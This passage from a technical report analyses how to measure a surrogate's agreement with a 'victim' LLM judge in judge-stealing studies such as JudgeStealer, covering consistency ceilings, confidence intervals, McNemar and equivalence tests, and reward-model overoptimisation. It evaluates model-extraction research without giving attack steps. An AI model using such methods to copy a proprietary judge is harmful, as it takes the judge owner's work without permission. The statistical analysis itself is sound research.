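| Copies the fixed pairs and flips a coin on the rest | 70 | 15 | 85% |

The exact copy scores lower on preference agreement than a model that always gives the victim's likelier verdict, because the copy sometimes gives the less likely verdict on a run where the victim gives the likelier one. The copy also scores about the same as a surrogate that contradicts the victim on four pairs where the victim's verdict never changes. Someone who wants a cheap replacement for the victim may prefer the more consistent model, but someone studying how the victim behaves would want the copy despite its lower score.

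If the victim can also return a tie, each pair has three outcome probabilities. Self-agreement on the pair is the sum of their squares, and the ceiling is the largest of the three.

### Estimating both from repeated queries

To estimate self-agreement, the researcher queries the victim $n$ times on each pair with the same prompt, settings and order. If the victim answers "first" $k$ times and "second" the other $n-k$ times, the share of run pairs that match is

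$$\frac{k(k-1) + (n-k)(n-k-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The average of this share over the test pairs is an unbiased estimate of $s$, even with only two queries per pair, provided the runs are independent. Caching breaks this independence. Ayyagari suggests switching it off where the provider allows it. The alternative is to add a meaningless string to each prompt, though the estimate then also reflects a little of the victim's sensitivity to wording.

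The ceiling is harder to estimate because the obvious method, averaging the share of runs that gave the most common verdict, is biased upwards. On a pair where the victim chooses at random, the true value is 50%. But with three runs, at least two must agree, and the most common verdict's share averages 75%. It still averages 62% with ten runs and 56% with 50. One remedy is to use half of the runs to identify the likelier verdict and the other half to measure how often the victim gives it. This estimate is biased slightly downwards, because the first half sometimes identifies the wrong verdict, so the two estimates bracket the ceiling.

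Self-agreement alone also gives limits. For two verdicts,

$$s \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2s-1}}{2}.$$

The lower limit follows from the comparison above. The upper limit is what the ceiling would be if every pair were equally uncertain, and variation between pairs can only lower the ceiling. In the example, $s = 87.4\%$, so the ceiling lies between 87.4% and 93.2%, and its true value is 91%. If ties are allowed, the upper limit becomes $(1 + \sqrt{6s-2})/3$.

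Haldar and Hockenmaier's Qwen3 judge agreed with itself at most 74.2% of the time, so no surrogate could expect to match more than about 85.5% of its verdicts on those conversations. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2, the highest match rate a surrogate could expect is between 90% and 95%. If Claude was equally consistent on the pairs that Sun and colleagues used, its inconsistency cannot explain why their best surrogate of it reached only 81.3%.

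### What one stored verdict cannot show

Sun and colleagues kept only one verdict per prompt, which is enough to calculate preference agreement but not to explain it. Suppose a surrogate that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt matches 87% of the stored verdicts. The victim may be perfectly consistent, in which case the surrogate has misjudged 13% of the pairs. Or the victim may be inconsistent on many pairs, and the surrogate may give the victim's more likely verdict every time. These cases can't be distinguished with one verdict per prompt, because a mismatch could mean either that the surrogate was wrong or that the victim happened to give its less likely answer. More test pairs would not help, since each would still have only one verdict.

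Querying the victim a second time on a sample of the pairs would often show whether a plateau comes from the surrogates or from the victim's inconsistency. Sun and colleagues' surrogates of GPT-5.4 stopped improving much beyond 4 billion parameters, and the best reached 90.7%. If GPT-5.4's self-agreement on those pairs were 99%, the ceiling would be at least 99%, and the plateau would have to come from the surrogates. If self-agreement were 85%, the ceiling would be at most about 92%, and the best surrogate would be close to it.

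The researcher can also replace the single stored verdict with the majority verdict from several trials. In Yagubyan's data, one trial matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time. A majority of three trials matched it about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% required 11 trials. For the 15 least stable pairs, reaching 90% agreement required 15 trials.

Setting the victim's temperature to 0 is cheaper, but the resulting verdict need not be the one the victim gives most often at its usual temperature. When a judge reasons first, choosing the most probable next word at every step produces a single line of reasoning, which may end in the minority verdict. Haldar and Hockenmaier's results on a different task, spotting factual errors in summaries, are consistent with this. Majority votes over three runs were 1.4 to 3 points more accurate than the same judges with sampling off, so the two methods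 must have given different answers on some summaries. If the victim's users run it at temperature 1, a test at temperature 0 measures the surrogate's fidelity to a somewhat different judge.

### Dividing by the ceiling

Dividing the agreement rate by the ceiling can correct for the victim's inconsistency. If two surrogates each match their victims on 87% of pairs, and the ceilings are 91% for the first and 99% for the second, the corrected scores are 95.6% and 87.9%. The first surrogate has come much closer to the best possible result for its victim, even though their raw rates are equal.

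Dividing the agreement rate by the ceiling does not remove chance agreement. If a victim has $p = 0.6$ on every pair, its ceiling is 60%, and a surrogate that flips a coin gets a corrected score of $50/60 = 83\%$. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from both the agreement rate $A$ and the ceiling $C$ gives $(A - b)/(C - b)$, which is zero for the coin-flipper when $b$ is 50%. The baseline can also be the agreement rate between an unrelated judge and the victim.

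Nor does dividing by the ceiling help the exact copy. In the worked example it gets $87.4/91 = 96\%$, while the surrogate that never varies gets 100%. A measure that treats the exact copy correctly needs the surrogate's self-agreement as well. If $r$ is the probability that the surrogate picks the first response, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p - r)^2\big] = \frac{s_{\text{victim}} + s_{\text{surrogate}}}{2} - A.$$

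The left side is the average squared difference between the two models' preference probabilities, and two runs of each model are enough to estimate every quantity on the right. The average is zero for the exact copy, 0.027 for the surrogate that always gives the likelier verdict, and 0.067 for the one that also reverses four fixed pairs. The exact copy and the surrogate with reversed pairs are almost tied on agreement, but this measure clearly separates them. It doesn't show which pairs the models differ on.

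A ceiling also applies only to the conditions under which the researcher measured it. Closer pairs, another prompt, a higher temperature or a new model version can change it.

### Separating repeat noise from a new version

Repeating a query within minutes usually measures only repeat noise, while repeating it months later may also capture a change of model. Researchers cannot always tell from a model's name which version they are using. Ayyagari queried the judges under general names instead of dated versions. The service reported the same version throughout, but the provider could have changed how it ran the model without changing that label.

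The equation above can separate the two effects if the old version of the victim takes the surrogate's place. The researcher queries the victim twice on a fixed set of pairs when collecting the training verdicts, and twice more on the same pairs at test time. Suppose agreement is 95% within each period and 90% between them. The average squared change in preference probability is then $0.95 - 0.90 = 0.05$, the same as if the victim had completely reversed its verdict on one pair in twenty. If the victim had not changed, agreement between the periods would also have been 95%, apart from sampling error.

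The first set of repeats has to be collected at the start because the old version may become unavailable. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one was withdrawn from the platform during the study. Ayyagari did compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6. On Arena-Hard, the two versions ranked about 5 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Their flip rates were 5.16% and 3.57%, so repeat noise can also change with the version. The comparison of rankings does not show how often the versions disagreed on individual response pairs.

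*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4-1106 matched 84.2% of the labels in the JudgeLM test set. Most of those labels came from GPT-4, so the figure resembles a self-agreement rate. But GPT-4-1106 was a later version, and the mismatches could have come from that change, a possible difference in prompts, Zhu and colleagues' re-annotation of the labels to match human preferences, or random variation between runs. Without repeated verdicts on each pair, we can't tell how much each contributed to the 15.8% disagreement. A surrogate can also score above 84.2%. Zhu and colleagues' largest reached 90.06% against JudgeLM's labels, which is possible because a model trained on an older version's verdicts can match them better than the newer version does.

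## Sampling error and comparisons between surrogates

A test uses a limited number of response pairs, so a second test on new pairs from the same distribution would give a slightly different agreement rate. With a few hundred pairs, this sampling error can be larger than the differences researchers report between surrogates.

### The margin around one agreement rate

If the researcher draws $N$ pairs independently, an agreement rate $A$ has a standard error of

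$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{N}}.$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of $A$. If researchers repeated the test many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. At 77% agreement on 300 pairs, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points and the margin of error is 4.8 points, so the interval runs from 72.2% to 81.8%. Halving the margin requires four times as many pairs.

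Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beneath every score, along with the number of questions. This standard error already includes the noise from the victim's verdicts varying between repeated runs, since each stored verdict contains that noise. Averaging several verdicts per pair reduces this part of the error. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce it, because this can increase the variance between questions.

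### Several pairs from one prompt

The formula assumes independent pairs, but researchers often make several pairs from one prompt, as Sun and colleagues did with their three responses. Suppose the victim ranks a prompt's responses $a$, $b$, $c$ from best to worst, and the surrogate overrates $c$ and puts it first. The surrogate then gets both pairs containing $c$ wrong, so one misjudged response causes two mismatches.

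If each prompt supplies $k$ pairs, and matches on two pairs from the same prompt have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the agreement rate is larger by a factor of

$$1 + (k-1)\rho.$$

With three pairs per cluster and a correlation of 0.3 within clusters, the sampling variance grows by a factor of $1 + 2 \times 0.3 = 1.6$. The standard error therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.6}$, about 1.26, and 6,000 such pairs give the same precision as 3,750 independent ones.

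| Test pairs | 95% margin at 77% agreement, independent pairs | 95% margin, three pairs per prompt, $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.8 points | 6.0 points |
| 2,000 | 1.8 points | 2.3 points |
| 6,000 | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |

Sun and colleagues do not report this correlation, but data from other tests suggest that 0.3 is plausible. MGSM asks each mathematics question in ten languages. Miller found that allowing for these clusters raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled.

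The researcher doesn't need to know $\rho$ to correct for it. If every prompt has three pairs, the simplest method is to average their agreement results into one score per prompt (0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1) and calculate the standard error from those scores, with the number of prompts as the sample size.

Resampling by prompt, a form of bootstrap, also works when prompts supply different numbers of pairs. For a test with 300 prompts, a program draws 300 of them at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the pairs from each drawn prompt, including any verdicts on both orders of a pair or from repeated queries, and recalculates the agreement rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions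 instead of their individual paraphrases. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, but it is convenient for kappa or for agreement divided by the ceiling, whose standard errors are harder to derive.

### Two surrogates on the same pairs

When two surrogates judge the same pairs, comparing their separate confidence intervals wastes information. Both surrogates match the victim on the easy pairs and both miss some of the difficult ones, but these pairs don't help determine which surrogate is more faithful. McNemar's test (1947) uses only the pairs on which exactly one surrogate matches the victim. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses the test to check whether a compressed language model is less accurate than the original. The test also applies to surrogates if "correct" means "matches the victim".

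Suppose two surrogates judge 2,000 independent pairs:

| | Surrogate B matches the victim | Surrogate B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate A matches the victim | 1,440 | 110 |
| Surrogate A does not | 90 | 360 |

A agrees with the victim on 77.5% of pairs and B on 76.5%. If they were equally faithful, each of the 200 pairs on which only one matches would be equally likely to favour either. With $b$ pairs favouring A and $c$ favouring B, the test statistic is

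$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(110-90)^2}{200} = 2,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.16. Two equally faithful surrogates would produce a gap at least this large in about 16% of tests, so the result is weak evidence that A is better. *LLMAdBench* uses a more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference between $b$ and $c$ before squaring it, which raises the p-value to 0.18.

The standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{b+c}/N$, or 0.71 points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 2.4 points. If the researcher treated the two rates as coming from separate sets of pairs, the standard error would be 1.33 points. Comparing both surrogates on the same pairs therefore reduces the standard error by more than tripling the number of test pairs would.

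Even so, 2,000 pairs are too few to detect a one-point difference reliably. If A really were one point better and the surrogates differed this way on 10% of pairs, the test would reach $p < 0.05$ only 29% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require about 7,850 independent pairs.

McNemar's test also assumes independent pairs. With three pairs per prompt, the researcher can average the difference between the surrogates within each prompt, or resample prompts while keeping both surrogates' verdicts together. If clustering multiplied the variance of the difference by 1.6, the p-value in the example would rise from 0.16 to 0.26.

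### JudgeStealer's ablations

Sun and colleagues use three criteria to decide which examples to send to the victim. To measure what each criterion contributes, they ran an ablation, training a surrogate for each combination of the three switched on or off. The victim was GPT-5.4 and the surrogate was Qwen3-1.7B.

| Selection criteria in use | Agreement on Alpaca | Agreement on GPT4All |
|---|---|---|
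| All three | 77.1% | 78.3% |
| Two (three variants) | 76.4–76.9% | 77.3–78.3% |
| One (three variants) | 77.2–77.4% | 78.0–78.2% |
| None | 75.8% | 74.0% |

The paper concludes that the criteria complement each other, but acknowledges that some variants do slightly better on Alpaca. For pairwise verdicts on Alpaca, all three single-criterion variants scored above the full three-criterion method, and all three two-criterion variants scored below it. It is hard to see why two criteria would do worse than either one or three, so this pattern looks more like noise than complementary effects.

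The largest change on Alpaca is 1.3 points. To judge whether sampling error could explain it, a reader needs the number of test pairs and the share on which only one of the two surrogates matched the victim. Sun and colleagues report neither, and they give no confidence intervals or repeated training runs. The main method's scores for single responses and rankings on Alpaca are all multiples of 1/2,000, which suggests 2,000 prompts and 6,000 pairs, but the results for two other victims pointed to 900 pairs. The next table shows the p-value for a 1.3-point difference with 6,000 pairs and with 900, after multiplying the variance by 1.6 to account for clustering.

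| Share of pairs on which only one surrogate matches | 900 test pairs | 6,000 test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.49 | 0.08 |

The same 1.3 points could be fairly good evidence of a difference or almost no evidence of one. The 4.3-point drop on GPT4All when all the criteria are off is stronger evidence, with a p-value of about 0.02 even in the least favourable of these four cases.

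Testing seven variants also makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), Gemini alone was right on 17 of 546 cases and Grok alone on 6, which gave a p-value of 0.035. This was the second smallest of four, so Holm's correction tripled it to 0.104. With seven comparisons, the 0.01 in the table would become about 0.08. Another option is to begin with a single test of whether any of the variants differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes such a test, which reduces to the ordinary paired comparison when there are only two models.

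On Alpaca, the variant with no selection criteria still beat the random-sampling baseline, which scored 56.3%, by 19.5 points, so nearly all of the main method's advantage over that baseline must come from something other than selection. Sun and colleagues also tried using all 600 victim queries to get pairwise verdicts directly, instead of deriving them from scores. Agreement was then 83.2% on Alpaca, 6.1 points above the main method, and 75.3% on GPT4All, 3.0 points below it. They describe the main method as "competitive" on Alpaca, although the 6.1-point gap is almost five times as large as the biggest effect of selection there.

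### Differences between training runs

More test pairs would not settle whether the selection criteria help, because each variant appears to be a single trained model. Training involves randomness, such as the order of the examples, so the same method can produce a somewhat different surrogate each time. McNemar's test and resampling by prompt both treat the two surrogates as fixed, so they can show that one trained model is more faithful than another, but not that its training method is better.

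Sun and colleagues' own tables suggest that this variation could matter. They report results for what seems to be the same surrogate in two places, with the same model, victim and type of fine-tuning. Agreement on GPT4All is 78.3% in one and 77.4% in the other, and on Alpaca it is 77.1% and 76.9%. If the difference comes from retraining, a gap of 0.9 points on GPT4All can arise with no change of method. Only two of the seven variants moved GPT4All agreement by more than that, one by 1.1 points and the other by 4.3. (The two tables may instead reflect different test pairs.)

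Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated the effect of ignoring variation between training runs. When runs differed substantially, intervals based on resampling test items alone contained the true difference between methods about 53% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Averaging over more runs did not help, because the intervals still left out this variation. Knopov and Shvai propose training each method several times and treating each run's score as one observation, or resampling both runs and test items.

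*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports a similar problem in a comparison of two ways to compress a language model. Each method relies on a small random sample of text, and drawing a different sample was enough to reverse which method scored higher in five of eight tests. The 1.3-point change on Alpaca could be just as unstable, but we can't check this with a single run per variant.

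### Showing equivalence

A p-value of 0.16 does not show that two surrogates are equally faithful. In the McNemar example, the 95% interval still allows an advantage of more than two points for A. A test on few enough pairs will fail to detect almost any difference, so treating non-significance as equivalence would make equivalence easier to claim with less data.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting the results, the researcher chooses a margin $m$, the smallest difference in agreement that would matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true difference $\Delta$ is at least that large in one direction or the other:

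$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge m.$$

The usual procedure is TOST, short for "two one-sided tests". The first test checks whether $\Delta$ is above $-m$ and the second whether it is below $m$, and the researcher can claim equivalence only if both succeed. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for $\Delta$ to lie entirely between $-m$ and $m$. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at one end.

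The table applies a margin of two points to four possible results, assuming independent pairs.

| Test pairs | Only A matches / only B matches | Difference | McNemar p-value | 90% interval | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11 / 9 | 1 point | 0.65 | −2.7 to 4.7 | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 110 / 90 | 1 point | 0.16 | −0.2 to 2.2 | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 100 / 100 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.2 to 1.2 | Yes |
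| 20,000 | 1,100 / 900 | 1 point | below 0.001 | 0.6 to 1.4 | Yes |

The test with 2,000 pairs and a one-point gap does not establish whether the surrogates differ or are equivalent. The test with 20,000 pairs shows that they differ, but by less than the chosen equivalence margin.

If the surrogates are in fact equally faithful, and $d$ is the share of pairs on which only one of them matches the victim, the number of independent pairs needed for an 80% chance of success is approximately

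$$N = \frac{d\,(1.645 + 1.28)^2}{m^2}.$$

With $d = 10\%$ and a margin of two points, this is about 2,140 pairs. A one-point margin requires four times as many. If clustering increases the variance, it raises either number by the same factor. Singh gives a similar formula with 0.84 in place of 1.28, which yields about 1,550 pairs. That seems too few, because both one-sided tests have to succeed, and under the power formula that Knopov and Shvai derive, 1,550 pairs would give only about a 60% chance of that.

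The margin has to come from the surrogate's purpose, not the data, because a researcher who has seen the interval can always choose a margin wide enough to contain it. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which tests whether an LLM can replace a human annotator, sets the margin as a fraction of the variation among human annotators. A researcher could similarly use a fraction of the victim's disagreement with itself, though equivalence would then be easier to claim for an inconsistent victim.

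Claims of equivalence rarely include a margin. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original and found none with a numerical margin set in advance. The item-by-item results were not released for any of them either, so readers could not run the test themselves.

Surrogates with equal agreement rates can still give different verdicts, as they do on at least 200 of the 2,000 pairs in the table's third row. Singh found the same in public results for compressed models, where the two models being compared had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons but were right on different items in 128 of them.

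To claim that two training methods are equivalent, researchers need several runs of each. Knopov and Shvai revisited an experiment with two runs per method and found that it had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence within its chosen margin. Even if the methods were identical, the experiment would have needed 12 runs of each for an 80% chance. By their formula, if a surrogate's agreement rate has a standard deviation of one percentage point between runs, showing that two methods are equivalent to within one percentage point takes about 18 runs of each.

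## How the choice of test pairs changes the result

More test pairs narrow the margin of error around an agreement rate, but the rate applies only to the kind of pairs in the test. The surrogate may agree with the victim much less often on other prompts or on responses from other models. The confidence interval does not account for this risk, because it applies only to new pairs from the same distribution.

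### Clear pairs and close pairs

Agreement depends heavily on how many of the pairs are close. Suppose a surrogate matches the victim on 98% of clear pairs, where one response is obviously better, and on 60% of close ones. If a share $w$ of the test pairs are clear, overall agreement is

$$A = 0.98w + 0.60(1-w).$$

The same surrogate's agreement with the victim judge falls from 82.8% to 67.6% when the test set changes from 60% clear pairs and 40% close ones to 20% clear and 80% close.

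A difference this large can reverse a comparison between studies. Suppose a second surrogate matches the victim on 99% of clear pairs and 68% of close ones, which is better than the first surrogate on both kinds. It still scores only 74.2% on the harder mix, while the first surrogate scores 82.8% on the easier mix.

Researchers often set the mix unintentionally through the rule they use to make pairs. Sun and colleagues chose their response models at random, which probably produced many lopsided pairs. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) paired a correct and an incorrect response from the same model, so that a judge could not rely on style differences between models. They sampled 20 answers to each question from each model and dropped the question for that model if the answers were all right or all wrong. This removed easy questions for strong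 models and hard questions for weak ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, only 47% of the questions from DeepScaleR, a set of competition mathematics problems, remained, and these were mostly of medium difficulty for that model.

### Reporting by margin, task and source

A researcher can avoid most of this confusion by reporting agreement separately for each kind of pair, along with each kind's share of the test set. Readers can then weight the agreement rates by the mix of pairs they expect to see.

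A researcher can separate clear pairs from close ones by the victim's margin, such as the difference between its pointwise scores for the two responses. The surrogate's own confidence is less suitable, because pairs it judged confidently but wrongly would be counted as clear. Sorting by confidence still shows how much accuracy can vary within one test set. Huang and colleagues split test sets in half by how concentrated a judge's output probabilities were. JudgeLM-7B, the smallest of Zhu and colleagues' surrogates of GPT-4, was right on 89.4% of the more confident half of its own test set. Its overall accuracy was 82.4%, so it must have been right on about 75% of the other half.

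The queries used to sort pairs into close and clear should be separate from the ones that supply the reference verdicts. The victim's scores on a close pair may happen to be far apart in one run. If the same run also supplies the reference, the pair counts as clear, but a second run might reverse its verdict.

Each group also has its own ceiling. If the ceiling on close pairs is 65%, an agreement rate of 60% is only five points below it. Reporting the judge's self-agreement for each group helps readers see how near the surrogate comes to that group's ceiling.

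Separating results by task and by the model that wrote the responses can reveal weaknesses that the margin does not, but it makes each estimate less precise. If a researcher divides 300 independent pairs into six equal groups, the 95% margin of error at 80% agreement is about 11 percentage points in each group.

### Four fine-tuned judges outside their own test sets

Huang and colleagues (2024) give the clearest example of how much a familiar test set can inflate a surrogate's score. They ran the public versions of four fine-tuned judges on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and Prometheus were trained on GPT-4's judgments, PandaLM on GPT-3.5's and Auto-J on people's. The percentages in the table are accuracy against each set's labels. GPT-4 labeled JudgeLM's set, and people labeled PandaLM's and Auto-J's. The last column gives the correlation with GPT-4's grades of single responses.

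| Judge | JudgeLM set | PandaLM set | Auto-J set | Prometheus set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

JudgeLM-7B's accuracy was within two points of GPT-4-1106's on the JudgeLM test set but almost eight points lower on PandaLM's. Its accuracy fell by 14 points between the two sets, but GPT-4-1106's also fell by 8, so part of the drop came from harder pairs or less consistent labels. The widening gap between the two models is better evidence of poor generalisation than JudgeLM-7B's drop in accuracy.

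Prometheus scored low on pairwise comparisons because it had learned to grade one response at a time. When Huang and colleagues had it grade the two responses separately and compared the grades, its accuracy on JudgeLM's set rose from 24.6% to 54.2%.

JudgeLM did worst on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one response follows the instruction and the other does not. In LLMBar's four adversarial sets, the wrong response looks better on the surface, for example because it is longer or more fluent. On one of these sets, Neighbor, JudgeLM-7B chose correctly on 23.1% of pairs and GPT-4-1106 on 64.2%. The other three fine-tuned judges scored between 16.5% and 22.4%. Huang and colleagues conclude that these judges favour superficial quality, and that their high scores on familiar pairs may partly depend on that preference.

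Their broader explanation is that fine-tuning turns a general model into a classifier for one task. To test this, they trained three more judges on JudgeLM's data: two versions of Vicuna-7B and a DeBERTa model about one-twentieth of the size. All three scored between 81.3% and 82.4% on JudgeLM's test set, so the test hardly distinguished them. Their verdicts also agreed more with one another's (F1 scores of 83 to 85) than with GPT-4's (64 to 65), so models trained on the same labels evidently shared tendencies that GPT-4 lacked.

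The judging prompt is also part of the test distribution. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM-7B's accuracy on its own test set from 82.4% to 68.6%. When instructed to reason before giving a verdict, JudgeLM kept to its usual format and gave no reasoning. Auto-J did slightly worse on three tests for factual errors with a prompt adapted to the task than with its ordinary prompt, although an adapted prompt helped it on a safety test. If a surrogate ignores the criteria in its prompt, testing it with only one prompt will not reveal this.

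### What two accuracies imply about agreement

Huang and colleagues mostly report accuracy, but two accuracies on the same pairs limit how often the judges can agree. Let $a$ be the victim's accuracy and $b$ the surrogate's. If exactly one of them is right about a pair, their verdicts must differ. This happens on at least a share $|a-b|$ of pairs, so

$$A \le 1 - |a-b|.$$

The limit also holds when judges can declare ties. For JudgeLM-7B and GPT-4-1106 on Neighbor, the limit is $1 - (0.642 - 0.231) = 58.9\%$. They would reach it only if GPT-4-1106 was right on every pair that JudgeLM got right and they gave the same verdict whenever both were wrong. If their errors were independent and neither declared ties, they would agree on about 42% of pairs.

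| Test set | JudgeLM-7B accuracy | GPT-4-1106 accuracy | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 84.2% | 98.2% |
| PandaLM | 68.2% | 75.8% | 92.4% |
| SALAD-Bench (safety) | 82.5% | 98.8% | 83.7% |
| MT-Bench | 48.7% | 66.9% | 81.8% |
| LLMBar, Natural | 62.0% | 93.5% | 68.5% |
| LLMBar, GPTOut | 46.8% | 76.6% | 70.2% |
| LLMBar, Neighbor | 23.1% | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| LLMBar, Manual | 28.3% | 75.0% | 53.3% |
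| LLMBar, GPTInst | 26.1% | 76.6% | 49.5% |

On GPTInst, JudgeLM must have disagreed with GPT-4-1106 on more than half of the pairs. Random guessing would have matched GPT-4-1106 more often, assuming GPT-4-1106 always chose one of the two responses. The upper limit on agreement is informative only when the two judges' accuracies differ substantially. On JudgeLM's own test set, the limit is 98.2%, so almost any agreement rate is possible.

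These limits apply to GPT-4-1106. An older version of GPT-4 labelled JudgeLM's training data, and it may have made more of the same mistakes as JudgeLM. But to match JudgeLM on 90% of the Neighbor pairs, it could have been right on at most 33.1% of them, about half of GPT-4-1106's accuracy. The difference between versions would have to be very large to account for the result.

### Newer judges, new questions and new response models

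Huang and colleagues tested judges built on 2023 models. Singh and colleagues trained newer judges on GPT-4o's judgments. They varied whether the judge had seen the test questions in training and whether older or newer models had written the responses. None of the test responses had appeared in training. The study measured consistent accuracy, which counts a judge as right only if it picks the correct response in both orders of presentation, so a judge that flips a coin each time would score 25%. The table gives the results on DeepScaleR for Mistral-24B, the largest of the three base models, with the training method that generally scored highest.

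| Version of Mistral-24B | Older models' responses, seen questions | Older models' responses, new questions | Newer models' responses, seen questions | Newer models' responses, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0% | 40.8% | 37.7% | 38.0% |
| Trained on older models' responses | 76.9% | 71.4% | 71.9% | 65.2% |
| Trained on newer models' responses | 75.7% | 68.5% | 81.3% | 71.1% |

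Testing on questions that were also used in training inflated the scores. The judge trained on newer models' responses scored 81.3% on questions it had seen and 71.1% on new ones. The untrained model did about equally well on both sets, so the seen questions were not easier. Across all three base models and three training methods, accuracy on DeepScaleR was lower on new questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points.

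The effect of the response source is harder to isolate. On new questions, the accuracy of the judge trained on older models' responses fell from 71.4% to 65.2% when newer models wrote the responses. The untrained model's score also fell, by almost three points, which suggests that the newer models' pairs were harder to judge, although Singh and colleagues treat such drops as a failure to generalise. Comparing judges on the same test set is fairer. On new questions with newer models' responses, training on newer rather than older models' responses raised accuracy from 65.2% to 71.1%. Across all nine combinations, the gain was between 0.3 and 7.6 points.

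These losses are much smaller than JudgeLM's on LLMBar, but they don't show that newer judges generalise better. Singh and colleagues changed less about the test, keeping the same kind of problem and the same judging prompt. They also measured accuracy against known answers, not agreement with GPT-4o. Before training, they used known answers to separate GPT-4o's correct judgments from its mistakes, so their judges were never meant to copy those mistakes. A comparable test of fidelity would measure agreement with the victim's verdicts on the same four test sets.

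When several pairs come from the same prompt, splitting the data by pair can also leak test verdicts into training. Suppose each prompt has three responses, as in Sun and colleagues' data, and a researcher randomly assigns 80% of the pairs to training. For 64% of the test pairs, the other two pairs from the same prompt are in the training data. In a third of those cases, the training verdicts imply the test verdict, because a victim that prefers $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$ presumably prefers $a$ to $c$. The surrogate could infer about 21% of the test verdicts this way without learning to judge responses. Putting all pairs from a prompt in the same split prevents this.

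Using different prompts for training and testing does not remove the effect of using the same response models in both. Sun and colleagues used a single pool of response models throughout, and they report no test in which a surrogate trained on Alpaca judged GPT4All prompts or the reverse. Their agreement rates therefore apply to the kinds of prompts and the response models that the surrogate saw in training.

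### When the surrogate chooses the responses

The distribution also changes when people use the surrogate to choose responses. In best-of-$n$ sampling, for example, a language model generates $n$ responses and the surrogate picks the one it scores highest. A response can score highest because it is good or because the surrogate overrates it, so overrated responses are more common among the chosen responses than among ordinary ones. The victim may not make the same errors, so it may give these overrated responses mediocre scores.

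Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with reward models. A 6-billion-parameter "gold" model (the victim, in this report's terms) labelled pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" models (the surrogates), with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. As responses were selected more strongly for a high proxy score, their gold score first rose and then fell, while their proxy score kept rising.

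For best-of-$n$ sampling, Gao and colleagues described the gain in the gold score as

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection has moved the responses from the model's usual output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and disappears at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more training comparisons led to better gold scores. Gao and colleagues expected proxies with equal loss on held-out data to hold up equally well under selection, but found only weak evidence for this. A good result on ordinary pairs may therefore not predict how a surrogate will behave under selection.

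A simplified example shows how selection affects preference agreement. Suppose the victim's scores for responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the surrogate's score is the victim's score plus independent normal noise with variance 0.25. The surrogate then scores 100 responses.

| Test pair | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| Two random responses | 85% |
| The surrogate's favourite and a random other response | 98% |
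| The surrogate's two favourites | 67% |

Selecting responses can thus raise or lower agreement, depending on how the researcher pairs them. Despite the 98% agreement, the surrogate overrates the response it scores highest, giving it an average score of 2.8 compared with 2.2 from the victim. The 67% is more relevant to someone who uses the surrogate to choose between strong candidates.

Real surrogates may do worse than this example. Gao and colleagues point out that if a proxy's only errors were independent noise of this kind, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. In their experiments the gold score fell, so the proxies' errors must have been more harmful than independent noise.

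More recent work relates the possible gain to the number of preference labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its preferences. They found that the gain in the gold score grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}},$$

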